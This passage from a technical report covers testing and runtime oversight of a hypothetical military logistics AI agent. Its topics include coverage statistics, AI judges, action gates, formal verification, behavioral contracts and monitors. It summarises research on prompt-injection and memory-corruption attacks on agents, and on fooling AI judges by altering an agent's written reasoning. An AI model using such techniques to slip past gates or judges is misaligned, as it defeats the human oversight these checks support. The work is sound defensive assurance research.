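Thirty runs of one scenario share the same reports, map and plan. In the worst case, the agent handles a scenario the same way every time, so the 480 runs count as only 16 independent runs and the bound rises to 17 per cent. The evidence on how agents vary between attempts suggests the true figure is between these figures.

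The mix of conditions in the tests is also artificial. A quarter of the runs contain a planted instruction, but in the field the enemy decides how many reports contain one. Old feeds and a near attack occur together in only 30 runs, though under jamming, in the last hours before the limit, nearly every cycle might combine the two. Thirty clean runs bound the failure rate in those conditions at 9.5 per cent. To estimate a rate for the whole deployment, testers would have to forecast how often each condition will occur in the war and weight the results accordingly.

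The same effort might be better spent running 480 different combinations once each. Any given triple of levels occurs in 16 of the 1,024 combinations, and a random choice of 480 would miss all 16 less than once in 20,000 attempts. These runs would almost certainly catch an agent that always failed on that triple, whereas the repeated design never tests three out of four triples. Repetition still shows whether the agent behaves consistently in the same situation, so it might be sensible to repeat a few scenarios and spread the remaining runs widely. This would require several hundred scenarios. A program could generate them from templates, but anything the template left out would be missing from every scenario.

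### Why covering pairs is not a reliability figure

Pair coverage counts the inputs that testers tried and does not estimate how often the agent fails. The case for relying on it comes from the failure records of conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two conditions triggered most software failures and that all or nearly all failures involved no more than six. If no failure in a system needs more than *t* conditions, then testing every combination of *t* conditions is in a sense as good as testing everything. NIST adds that testing pairs alone is not enough, because many failures require more than two conditions.

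The right value of *t* depends on the application. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) proposed choosing it based on a long failure history of similar systems. If no failure in that type of application had ever required more than four conditions to trigger it, testers might cover every combination of up to five. For the allocation agent, that would mean running all 1,024 combinations.

Nobody has such a history for agents in a headquarters, and the pattern may not hold for them. A conventional program may fail because a line of code handles "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2" wrongly, and one line rarely involves many variables. An agent's mistake may depend on how a sergeant worded a message, which is not among the five factors. An agent may also fail only sometimes under the same conditions, so one successful run with a pair of levels does not show that the agent handles that pair reliably.

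NIST and Virginia Tech are still developing versions of these methods for AI. NIST's project page, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, describes existing coverage measures as "terribly inadequate" for many of the problems of autonomous systems. The Pentagon's operational test office sent staff to the project's first workshop in 2024, which suggests some military interest.

Some direct evidence on pair coverage comes from models that answer questions about photographs. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,500 questions and degraded the photograph in five ways and the wording in five ways, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations per question. They ran every combination on four open models, so they could calculate exactly what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

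Their results show how an average can mislead. For two Qwen models, they looked at questions that the model answered correctly with no change and with each change applied alone. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the joint tests on those questions failed, which is close to the bound from 480 clean runs. Yet 26 per cent of the questions for one model, and 29 per cent for the other, failed under at least one combination of changes. Failures also clustered, with two or more failures on the same question about five times as common as they would have been if failures were independent and equally likely on every question.

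With a budget of 25 joint tests per question, the methods for choosing them found these shares of the affected questions:

| How testers choose the 25 tests | Affected questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| To cover every pair | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% |

Pair coverage did better than chance but worse than starting with the harshest conditions. Even questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum-strength changes still failed under other conditions in 11 to 14 per cent of cases. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered single questions, so these percentages may not carry over to a large agent that uses tools. The ranking still gives testers a reason to begin with the harshest conditions and to keep a record of every earlier agent's failures.

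### Coverage of rules and Tuan and Sanyal's pilot

A grid of conditions leaves most of the envelope's rules untested. None of the 16 tests gives the agent a reason to edit the task register or advise on a target. Testers therefore also need to measure the share of rules that at least one scenario exercises. Tuan and Sanyal, whose five-part envelope supplied some of the allocation agent's entries, define this share as regulatory coverage. They ran a pilot to test whether deriving scenarios from an ontology improves it.

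The pilot compared four ways of getting a language model to write test scenarios. The plain prompt gave only the agent's role and industry. The persona-based method crossed five types of user with six kinds of situation. Retrieval-augmented prompting added eight passages from the ontology. The ontology-grounded method supplied the full structured ontology, except for 30 per cent of its regulatory rules, which Tuan and Sanyal held back to reduce circularity.

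Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios for each of five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Together, the methods produced 1,800 scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal checked them against 125 requirements from laws and regulations, 25 per setting, and against 25 faults they injected into agents' instructions.

| Average result | Plain | Persona-based | Retrieval-augmented | Ontology-grounded |
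|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements covered | 41% | 33.1% | 45% | 48.3% |
| Specificity to the industry, from 1 to 5 | 4.59 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 4.77 |
| Faults that some scenario should reveal | 59% | 57% | 64% | 55% |
| Faults revealed in an actual run | 48% | 53% | 57% | 40% |

Only the 15-point lead in coverage over the persona-based method remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, not the smaller leads over plain and retrieval-augmented prompting. The pilot therefore gives no good reason to think that a structured ontology covers more rules than the same material as loose text. In Vietnamese banking, where the obligations are scattered across many circulars, the loose text covered more, 57 per cent against 49. Even the best method missed more than half of the requirements, while Tuan and Sanyal's design requires 95 per cent coverage before an agent is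 certified.

They repeated the experiment with two other models writing the scenarios, which brought the total to 5,400. The ontology-grounded method again beat the persona-based one, by 11 and 14 points, although its coverage fell to 40.3 and 30.1 per cent.

Most of these results concern scenarios rather than agents. An AI judge read each scenario and decided whether it tested a given requirement, how specific it was to the industry, and whether it should expose a given fault. Only the last row of the table uses agents' responses, and those agents had deliberate faults, so the row measures how well the scenarios expose known faults and doesn't estimate how often a working agent breaks a rule.

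The ontology-grounded scenarios did worst on that measure, at 40 per cent, but they reached 51 and 56 per cent when the other two models wrote them, so the low figure may be specific to one model. The methods did not differ significantly on the faults that a scenario should reveal, so scenarios that mention more rules may not catch more faults.

Several features of the pilot call for caution. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment. The same author designed both the ontology and the checklist used to test it, and the lead author founded the company behind the platform. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all of this and plan to have outside experts check the requirements.

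An agent would qualify for their certificate by passing at least 95 per cent of its scenarios. They describe the figure as illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached it. An agent that acts every hour and fails 5 per cent of the time would average more than one failure a day, so a headquarters could accept that rate only for errors that do little damage.

### Oracles that judge a trajectory

Coverage is of little use if the tests can't recognise a failure. An oracle that checks only the final assignments will miss a screen that moved away and came back. Richard and colleagues list other failures that a final answer can hide, including the wrong tool, the wrong parameters, steps in the wrong order and irreversible side effects. They point to two benchmarks from outside command that examine the path, TRAJECT-Bench by He and colleagues and AgentProcessBench by Fan and colleagues. These expose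 an agent's choice of tools, the arguments it passes, the order of dependent steps and the effectiveness of each step.

A program could answer many of the same questions about the allocation agent from the log of a run. It could check that the agent read a company's recorded task before ordering the company to move, and that the agent counted earlier orders before concluding that a support area would keep a company. These checks concern the agent's actions and their sequence, so they still work when the agent words its reasoning differently on every run or when engineers replace the model.

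Temporal logic gives testers an exact way to write such rules. Tuan and Sanyal's example is a US bank's duty to report large cash transactions:

□(amount > 10,000 ⇒ ◇ file report)

The box means "at every point in the run" and the diamond means "at this or some later point", so any transaction above $10,000 must eventually lead to a report. Without a deadline, no finite log can show a breach of such a rule, because an agent that has not filed by the end of the log might have filed a minute later. The allocation agent's duty to ask an officer needs a time limit for the same reason. A program can check a rule that the agent must hold if no answer comes within 15 minutes.

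Testers can't use logic of this kind to judge whether a reallocation was wise. Two experienced officers might send the same repair company to different areas, and both choices might be reasonable. Testers can ask several officers to rate the run, or compare runs in pairs. For example, they could run a scenario with and without the planted instruction and see whether the agent's orders change. The comparison doesn't require an agreed right answer, but testers must repeat the runs because the agent's orders may differ between runs anyway.

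The purpose of a test also affects what counts as a failure. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that planted faults in conversational agents and their tools. When a tool returned a wrong value, the agent often inferred the correct one from context, and the AI judge passed the run. That verdict is reasonable if the test is meant to assess the agent, but it leaves the tool's fault unreported. If the allocation agent guesses a unit's readiness correctly despite a faulty database, testers still need to know about the fault, because the agent may guess wrong next time.

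### AI judges as instruments

Reading 480 trajectories at ten minutes each would take an officer 80 hours, so testers have reason to use another AI model as a judge. The judge receives a written rubric and the record of a run, and returns a verdict. Richard and colleagues cite work by Zhuge and colleagues in which AI judges that gathered their own evidence were almost as reliable as human annotators on software tasks.

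Other results they cite are less encouraging. Lù and colleagues compared judges with expert annotations of agents' trajectories and found that none did well on every type of task. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a rubric without changing its meaning could change the verdict. Khalifa and colleagues raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent by altering agents' written reasoning while leaving their actions the same. An enemy who can influence what the allocation agent writes might therefore get the judge to approve a bad run. Showing the judge only the tool calls and their effects would remove that route, though the reports the agent read could still contain text aimed at the judge.

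A judge's errors also weaken the upper bound on the failure rate. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of failures, 480 runs without an alarm give a bound of about 0.8 per cent instead of 0.6. If it catches half, the bound is about 1.2 per cent. Testers can't calculate a bound without knowing the judge's detection rate.

Testers can measure how often the judge misses failures by giving it trajectories that officers have already found to be bad. If the judge flags all 59 independent examples, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of failures like those. The examples have to resemble the failures this agent would produce, and testers should repeat the measurement after any change to the rubric or the judge's model. They also need to test the judge on good trajectories to measure false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags 2 per cent of them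 would raise about ten false alarms in 480 good runs.

Wan and Wang ran a small check of this kind on their own grading. They reread 71 answers from the more fragile cases that the automated process had marked as failures, and upheld 57 of those marks after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. That error rate is tolerable in research on photographs, where nobody acts on a single verdict. Richard and colleagues conclude that AI judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. An AI judge could choose which of the allocation agent's runs the officers read first, provided they also read a random sample of the runs it passed.

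### Writing the coverage statement

A coverage statement for the allocation agent might read as follows, with invented results:

Testers ran one fixed version of the agent in simulation, 30 times on each of 16 scenarios. The scenarios covered all 160 pairs of levels of five declared factors, 160 of the 640 triples and 16 of the 1,024 full combinations. They exercised 17 of the envelope's 21 rules. A program checked every run for forbidden orders and missing approvals, and three officers read 120 runs. Neither found any failures. The tests did not vary the watch officer's workload, and every run stayed inside the envelope.

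The statement needs several figures because any one of them alone would mislead. "100 per cent pair coverage" and "1.6 per cent of combinations" describe the same 16 tests, and a supplier would prefer to print the first. The statement also has to name the oracle, since "no failures" means only that the program and the officers detected none.

A commander should ask about the four rules that no scenario tested. If one of them forbids the agent from adding tools, a gate would be a better remedy than more scenarios.

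## Checking actions before they take effect

A headquarters can write "never move a screening unit" into the allocation agent's instructions, or it can enforce the rule with a gate, a check outside the model that permits, blocks or refers an action before it takes effect. A rule in the instructions works only if the model follows it, whereas a gate is ordinary software that applies the rule to every order, and nothing the model reads can alter the gate.

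Models often follow instructions, but not reliably enough for the instructions to serve as an envelope. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) put strict rules into the prompts of seven models acting as financial advisers. Three broke almost none, while Mistral Large 3 averaged more than four breaches per six-turn conversation. Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that has them should make fewer requests that a gate must refuse.

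### One request through the gate

Suppose that at 14:00 the agent decides to move a maintenance company, coded M7, from Area 2 to Area 3. It cannot issue the order directly, so it fills in a request with fixed fields for function, unit, origin and destination. It may add its reasons for the watch officer to read, but the gate does not use them.

The gate then looks up the facts it needs. It has to get them from their original sources, because an agent that has misread M7's task would repeat the mistake in its request. Under the envelope set out earlier, the gate would compare these values:

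| Fact | Value at 14:00 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| M7 and Area 3 are on the envelope's lists | Yes | Yes |
| M7's task in the register | Maintenance | Maintenance |
| Age of the oldest logistics feed | 38 minutes | Under 60 minutes; ask an officer above 45 |
| Time until the next attack | 12 hours | Over 6 hours; ask an officer within 8 |
| Last confirmation of that time | 35 minutes ago | Within the past hour |
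| Companies on the road, including M7 | Two | At most three |
| Moves in 24 hours, including this one | Five | At most six |
| Companies left in Area 2, counting earlier orders | One | At least one |

Every value meets its requirement, so the gate permits the order. If the oldest feed had been 48 minutes old, the gate would have referred the request to the watch officer. If the register had listed M7 as screening, the gate would have blocked the order, whatever reasons the agent gave.

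Finally, the gate records the request, each fact with its source and time, the verdict, any decision by an officer, and the version of the rules in force. To keep track of that version, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) moves an agent's limits into a separately numbered "operating envelope" when they change faster than the rest of its specification. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, a framework in which the owner cryptographically signs the rules and signed receipts document how the system applied them. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the receipt since it was signed, but it cannot show that M7 was doing maintenance.

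### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have used a related design since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time. A switch hands control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from.

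Take a drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a boundary that it must not cross. If the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs *v*²/2*a* = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. A switch that checks the drone's position every half second must allow another 5 metres, because the drone may cover that distance before the next check. The simple controller therefore has to take over once the drone is within 15 metres of the boundary. (This assumes that the drone does not speed up between checks and that braking starts at once.)

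To rely on this, engineers must verify the braking, the switch, and the measurements of speed and distance. They don't need to prove anything about the complex controller. Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel analysis reduces what must be proved in the same way. ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017, sets out this approach for aircraft under the name run-time assurance.

The design's 15-metre limit and simple controller do not transfer easily to an agent in a headquarters. The limit comes from an equation of motion, but no equation gives the last moment at which a force can recover from a bad order. Bhardwaj makes a similar point about shielding, a method that derives the safety switch from a formal model of the environment, since nobody can supply such a model for an agent that works in open-ended language. The simple controller has no equivalent either, because software that could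 take over the allocation of repair companies in the middle of a battle would itself be hard to verify. Gates for language-model agents therefore mostly check one action at a time, and when a gate blocks an action, the agent usually has to stop, try something else or wait for a person.

### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the agent must ask the user. For the allocation agent, a movement order would trigger the rule, the software would check the unit's recorded task, and the response would be to stop unless that task was maintenance. A rule can also run a predefined action or have the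 model re-examine its own plan. Re-examination offers much weaker protection because it returns the decision to the model.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds and wrote rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The figure rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the relevant fault. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

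The second agent controlled a robot arm in household tasks. The rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks it carried out from as much as 79 per cent in a category to zero. They also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent, a relative drop of about 7 per cent. The third agent drove a simulated car and obeyed the law in all eight scenarios that had previously led to violations.

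Checking the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the code agent and 1.1 for the robot, while the agents' whole runs took 25.4 and 9.8 seconds. In the example envelope, waiting for a person matters much more than the software's delay, because the watch officer has up to 15 minutes to answer.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules. These rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs and 71 per cent of the robot's hazardous actions, and prevented five of the eight driving violations. Some rules were too strict, such as one that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant. Others were too lax, such as a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only in the fast lane. A headquarters could use a model to draft rules, but an officer would have to check what each rule permits as well as what it forbids.

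### A proof before deployment

Even a rule that an officer approves may contain a programming error. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to remove such errors before the agent runs. A user states a security requirement in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a short program, the policy *p*, and writes separate conditions that the policy must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. A program verifier then tries to prove

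{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post}

This means that whenever the preconditions hold before *p* runs, the postconditions hold when it finishes. For the allocation agent, a postcondition might be that the policy returns "permit" only if the task it received for the unit was maintenance. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample and the model revises its work. A successful proof covers every input that meets the preconditions, which testing usually cannot do.

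Miculicich and colleagues attacked agents built on four models, for instance by planting instructions in text or corrupting the agents' memory. They compared VeriGuard with a simpler guardrail that asks a language model whether each action complies with the policy:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Tasks completed, simple guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard | Tasks completed, no attack |
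|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% | 99.8% |

Both defences reduced successful attacks to zero, but VeriGuard let agents finish more of their work. When the researchers added its components one by one, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark cannot show how much the proof contributes. Any value the proof adds would be in cases the benchmark does not contain.

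The results also depend on how the system refuses. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task after a violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan let it complete 62.1 per cent of its tasks, but 11.9 per cent of attacks still succeeded. When the system also blocked the offending tool call, it stopped the attacks and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks. This suggests the gate should block a bad movement order and tell the agent why.

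Two further tests measured false blocks. VeriGuard made no mistakes on access to hospital databases. On web tasks, it caught 99 to 100 per cent of the forbidden actions, but 5 to 9 per cent of its refusals blocked permitted actions.

VeriGuard's weakest step comes after the proof, when a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the facts that the policy needs. In an example from the prompt that generates policies, a sentence gives an email address for one recipient and only a name for the other, yet the extraction returns addresses for both. A proven rule against writing to outsiders would then check an address that nobody supplied. The gate for M7 avoids this step because the request has fixed fields and the facts come from databases. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge as a related weakness that a person must confirm that the generated conditions match what the user meant. They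 don't report the delay in their main results, but a check that calls a language model will take longer than a simple rule, which takes a few milliseconds.

### Compliance with a stated probability

The contracts that Bhardwaj proposes promise less than a proof. A contract contains preconditions, rules about states, rules about actions, and recovery steps. Hard rules must never fail, while an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers quickly. The agent satisfies the contract with parameters (*p*, δ, *k*) if, over a session of fixed length, each of these has a probability of at least *p*:

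- every hard rule holds at every step;
- whenever the share of soft rules satisfied falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within *k* steps.

For the allocation agent, labelling notes could be a soft rule, since the agent can add a missing label at the next step. Moving only maintenance units would be a hard rule.

Recovery helps a great deal with soft rules. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without a breach. If it repairs 95 per cent of breaches in time, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95 per cent. Recovery does not help with hard rules. To keep a hard rule throughout the example envelope's 30 days (720 hourly cycles) with probability 0.99, the agent may break it in no more than about 1 cycle in 72,000. By the earlier formula, testers would need about 215,000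 cycles without a breach to show that. A gate is a more practical way to support the same claim.

Bhardwaj's main experiment compared 210 sessions under a contract with 210 without one. Average compliance with hard rules was 97.3 per cent under the contract and 96.1 per cent without it, and only two of the seven models improved significantly. These figures measure the share of rules satisfied, so they do not give the probability *p* in the definition. Suppose a contract has six hard rules and a session has six turns. An agent that broke one rule once in every session would score 97 per cent, but its probability of completing a session without a breach would be zero. Breaches continued under the contract, so the software in this experiment seems to have detected them without preventing them.

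The result that Bhardwaj emphasises is harder to accept. Sessions under a contract averaged 5.2 to 6.8 breaches of soft rules, which he says would have gone undetected in agents without a contract. But when he later ran the sessions without a contract through the same evaluator, it found at most 0.3 breaches per session. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the agents behaved worse under a contract. The evaluator may not have treated the two groups alike, but either way the difference is not evidence that contracts improve behaviour.

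In the experiment, the cloud provider's default content filter unexpectedly blocked 40 to 60 per cent of legitimate sessions because the contracts used words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. A headquarters would need to test for the same problem, because its routine messages mention attacks and targets. Bhardwaj reports a delay of under 10 milliseconds per action, but that almost certainly does not include the time taken by the language model that judged every turn in the experiments.

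The original framework estimated the reliability of several agents working together by multiplying their individual reliabilities, which is valid only if their failures are independent. A follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), tested this assumption in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the missions in which either did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

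This matters if the gate is a second language model. If two copies of a model each fail once in 100 cases, both would fail together once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. With a 90 per cent overlap, they fail together about once in 106, so the second copy adds almost nothing. The overlap may differ when one agent checks another's proposals, which the experiment did not measure. Even so, a gate that runs on the agent's own model should get little credit without evidence.

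### Plans that are safe but wrong

A plan can satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea. For example, the order to move M7 passes every line of the gate's table even if Area 3 has no broken vehicles. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in search and rescue with drones. An ordinary safety envelope keeps a drone away from obstacles and out of forbidden airspace, but it does not stop the drone from flying to the wrong forest and wasting its battery there.

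In their system, a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a child's mitten. A series of language-model steps describes the clue, judges its relevance and proposes areas to search. A cognition envelope then checks the proposal. Within the envelope, an independent model *M* uses the proposed decision *d* and the evidence *e* to produce a signal *s* = *M*(*d*, *e*), and a rule *G* uses the signal to decide whether the system may act.

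The independent model contains no language model. It divides the map into cells and gives each cell *c* a score

*p*(*c*) = *R*(*c*) × *A*(*c*)

*R* reflects whether the missing person could have walked there since the last sighting, given the terrain and the person's fitness. *A* reflects how strongly such people tend to be drawn to features such as trails and shorelines. The model averages the scores over the unsearched cells in each search area and rescales the averages to add up to 1, giving each area a score *q*. A second check estimates the time and battery power the search would use.

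The rule compares the proposed area with the alternatives in two ways. Its rank *r* runs from 1 for the best area to 0 for the worst, and its ratio ρ is its score divided by the best area's score. The envelope accepts the plan if both values reach their acceptance thresholds, alerts a person if either reaches a lower threshold, and otherwise rejects the plan. The thresholds depend on how uncertain the map is, measured by its normalised entropy

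*H* = −(1/log *n*) ∑ *q* log *q*

where *n* is the number of areas. *H* is 0 when one area has all the probability and 1 when all areas are equally likely. Each threshold moves in a straight line from a strict value at *H* = 0 to a loose one at *H* = 1.

Suppose five areas score 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives an *H* of 0.87. Suppose also that invented limits give, at that *H*, acceptance thresholds of 0.64 for rank and 0.45 for ratio, and alert thresholds of 0.44 and 0.33. A plan to search the second-best area has a rank and a ratio of 0.75, so the envelope accepts it. A plan to search the third-best has a rank of 0.50 and a ratio of 0.375, so it goes to a person. A plan to search the fourth-best scores 0.25 on both, so the envelope rejects it.

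Uncertainty loosens the acceptance thresholds as well as the alert thresholds, so a plan of a given rank and ratio can more easily pass without human review when the map is least informative. This makes sense in a search, where exploring is useful and a mistake mainly wastes time. But in a headquarters, where a bad move may expose troops, an officer should probably review more decisions when uncertainty is high.

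Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the envelope on ten simulated missions in five regions, half based on real searches. Each mission had seven variants, with different clues, weather or drones, and five values for the time since the last sighting. That makes 350 tests, although the results count 360. Before the map took the new clue into account, the outcomes were:

| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
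|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last sighting | 26% | 30% | 44% |

Acceptance rose in both groups after the map was updated to reflect the clue. The envelope clearly distinguishes near plans from far ones, but that does not show that it rejects the right plans. A mitten far from the last sighting could be the best lead in the search, and the study gives no false-block rate.

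Adding the clue to the map deals with that problem but makes the check less independent, because the map changes only when the language-model pipeline has rated the clue at least moderately relevant. If the pipeline mistakes a stranger's mitten for the child's, the map shifts towards it and the envelope becomes more likely to approve the search. The pipeline never made this mistake in 60 relevance judgements, though it missed three relevant clues. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues list overlap between the two sources of evidence as an open problem.

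The probability model took an average of 3 seconds for a region of about one square kilometre and a minute for one of 66 square kilometres. That is fast enough for an agent that reviews a force every hour, but too slow for a gun that defends a ship. The study reports no separate results for the cost check and has not yet tested the system on real flights.

An equivalent model for the allocation agent might forecast repair needs from vehicle numbers, distances driven and past breakdowns, and alert an officer when the agent sends a company where little work is likely. The search model can draw on studies of how lost people move. The repair model could draw on peacetime breakdown records, but these are a poor guide to battle damage, so the model would be least reliable in combat, when the staff would need it most.

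### What a gate proves

A correct gate blocks any order to move a unit unless the register lists the unit's task as maintenance. Even this guarantee requires every movement order to go through the gate. If the agent can also message a transport clerk who acts on what it says, a correct gate guarantees very little about which units move.

The claim also does not cover whether the register is correct. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by dividing each contract into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In its example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent is guaranteed to keep refunds within the authorised limit. For M7, the assumption is that the register is correct. Separating the assumption from the guarantee shows who must supply which evidence, since engineers can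 provide evidence about the gate but only the operations staff can provide it about the register. A fact may also change between approval and departure, so the gate should check M7's task again just before the company leaves.

A proof also does not show that the rules are complete, because a verifier checks the code only against the conditions that somebody wrote down. A gate that passes its proof can still release the company that repairs the screen's vehicles if no rule forbids it.

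A series of permitted orders can also do harm. The envelope allows six moves a day, and the agent could use all six to send M7 back and forth between Areas 2 and 3 every four hours. M7 would spend much of the day on the road and repair very little, even though each order passed the gate. A rule that a company must stay in an area for at least 24 hours would prevent this. Temporal rules over the sequence of tool calls, as in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision*, can express this requirement.

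Someone still has to think of each harmful series of moves, but a small envelope makes the search easier. With ten companies and four areas, the agent has at most 30 moves available at any moment. Six moves give up to 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences if the order matters and the exact timing does not. A computer could check all of them against a simple model of the support areas for any harm the staff had defined.

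## Detecting departures and falling back

A gate checks each order the agent gives, but the agent can leave its envelope without giving one. At 14:00 the order to move M7 from Area 2 to Area 3 passed every check, with the next attack 12 hours away. If the staff bring the attack forward to 18:00 at 14:20, the agent is outside its envelope because an attack is due within six hours, and M7 is already on the road. Detecting this requires a monitor that runs all the time, and somebody has to decide beforehand what happens when it raises an alarm.

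Hawkins and colleagues list several ways in which autonomous machines can end up outside their operating boundaries. Conditions may change without warning, as when a flash flood covers a road. The boundary may be vague, as when a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow encounters sleet. The machine may also detect the boundary too late, or detect it in time when nobody is ready to take over.

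### From a declared condition to an alarm

A machine often cannot measure a declared condition directly, so engineers have to choose a stand-in. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose operational design domain sets a maximum rainfall. The car has no rain gauge, but it has a sensor that controls the windscreen wipers, so its designers treat the rapid wiper setting as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the declared maximum. The allocation agent's envelope needs similar choices:

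| Declared condition | Possible stand-in | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every feed is less than 60 minutes old | The time of observation that the source stamps on each report | A clock is wrong, or a relay stamps old data with a new time |
| No attack is due within six hours | The time in the plan, the staff's hourly confirmation, the rate of ammunition issue | The staff confirm by habit, or the attack needs little ammunition |
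| The register shows each unit's real task | Agreement between the register and the unit's reported position | A company takes on a new task without moving |
| Reports are honest | Agreement between separate sources | The enemy deceives both |

Even the age of a feed, the easiest of these to measure, has some measurement error. Suppose the monitor reads the feeds every five minutes and the clocks may be three minutes out. When a reading first passes the 45-minute limit for asking the watch officer, the feed may really be 53 minutes old. If the officer then takes the full 15 minutes to answer, the approved order rests on data 68 minutes old. To keep the data within 60 minutes, the limit for asking the officer has to be 37 minutes (60 − 15 − 5 − 3). Otherwise the gate must check the feed again after the officer approves, and it will sometimes refuse an order the officer has just spent time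 reviewing.

With a single limit, a feed that hovers around it would also make the agent stop and restart every few minutes, handing its task to the officer each time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside for a minimum period after a departure. The allocation agent might stop at 60 minutes but resume only after every feed has stayed below 30 minutes for an hour.

Finally, the alarm has to trigger the fallback without the agent's approval. A crashed monitor can't raise an alarm, so the gate should block all orders unless it has received a signal from the monitor within, say, the past minute.

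Hawkins and colleagues have engineers test the system at four moments: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. At each moment the system may detect the boundary too early or too late, miss it, detect a boundary that does not exist, or hold its last result for the wrong length of time. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so engineers may also need simulation and analysis.

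### Missed departures and false alarms

The plan cannot reveal an attack that nobody has entered in it. The rate of ammunition issue might, since units usually draw more before they attack. Suppose the support areas issue 100 tonnes in an average ordinary hour and 160 in an average hour shortly before an attack. Suppose also that the hourly figures follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. In 30 days of hourly cycles, 2 per cent, or about 14 of 720, fall within six hours of an attack that the plan does not show. (All these numbers are invented.) The choice of threshold then has these results:

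| Alarm above | Departure hours missed | Ordinary hours with a false alarm | False alarms in 30 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 tonnes | 2.3% | 15.9% | 112 | 11% |
| 130 tonnes | 6.7% | 6.7% | 47 | 22% |
| 140 tonnes | 15.9% | 2.3% | 16 | 43% |
| 150 tonnes | 30.9% | 0.6% | 4 | 69% |

The earlier harm bound assumed that the system misses 5 per cent of departures. Achieving that rate here would require a threshold of about 127 tonnes, which would produce about 62 false alarms a month, or two a day. Ordinary hours outnumber departures by 49 to 1, so even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. An officer who has found nine out of ten alarms to be false will probably be slow to act on the next.

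Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes more evidence. If the monitor waits for two consecutive hourly readings above 120 tonnes, false alarms fall to 2.5 per cent and misses rise only to 4.5 per cent, provided the readings vary independently. But the second reading arrives an hour later, which is too long to wait when the attack is less than four hours away. A separate stand-in, such as fuel issues, could supply the extra evidence without the wait, unless the same clerk records both figures late.

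### Confidence that changes with the conditions

Separate alarms for each condition don't capture how conditions combine. Moderate rain, for example, may be harmless to a car at walking pace but dangerous at 60 km/h. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a single confidence score that accounts for several conditions at once.

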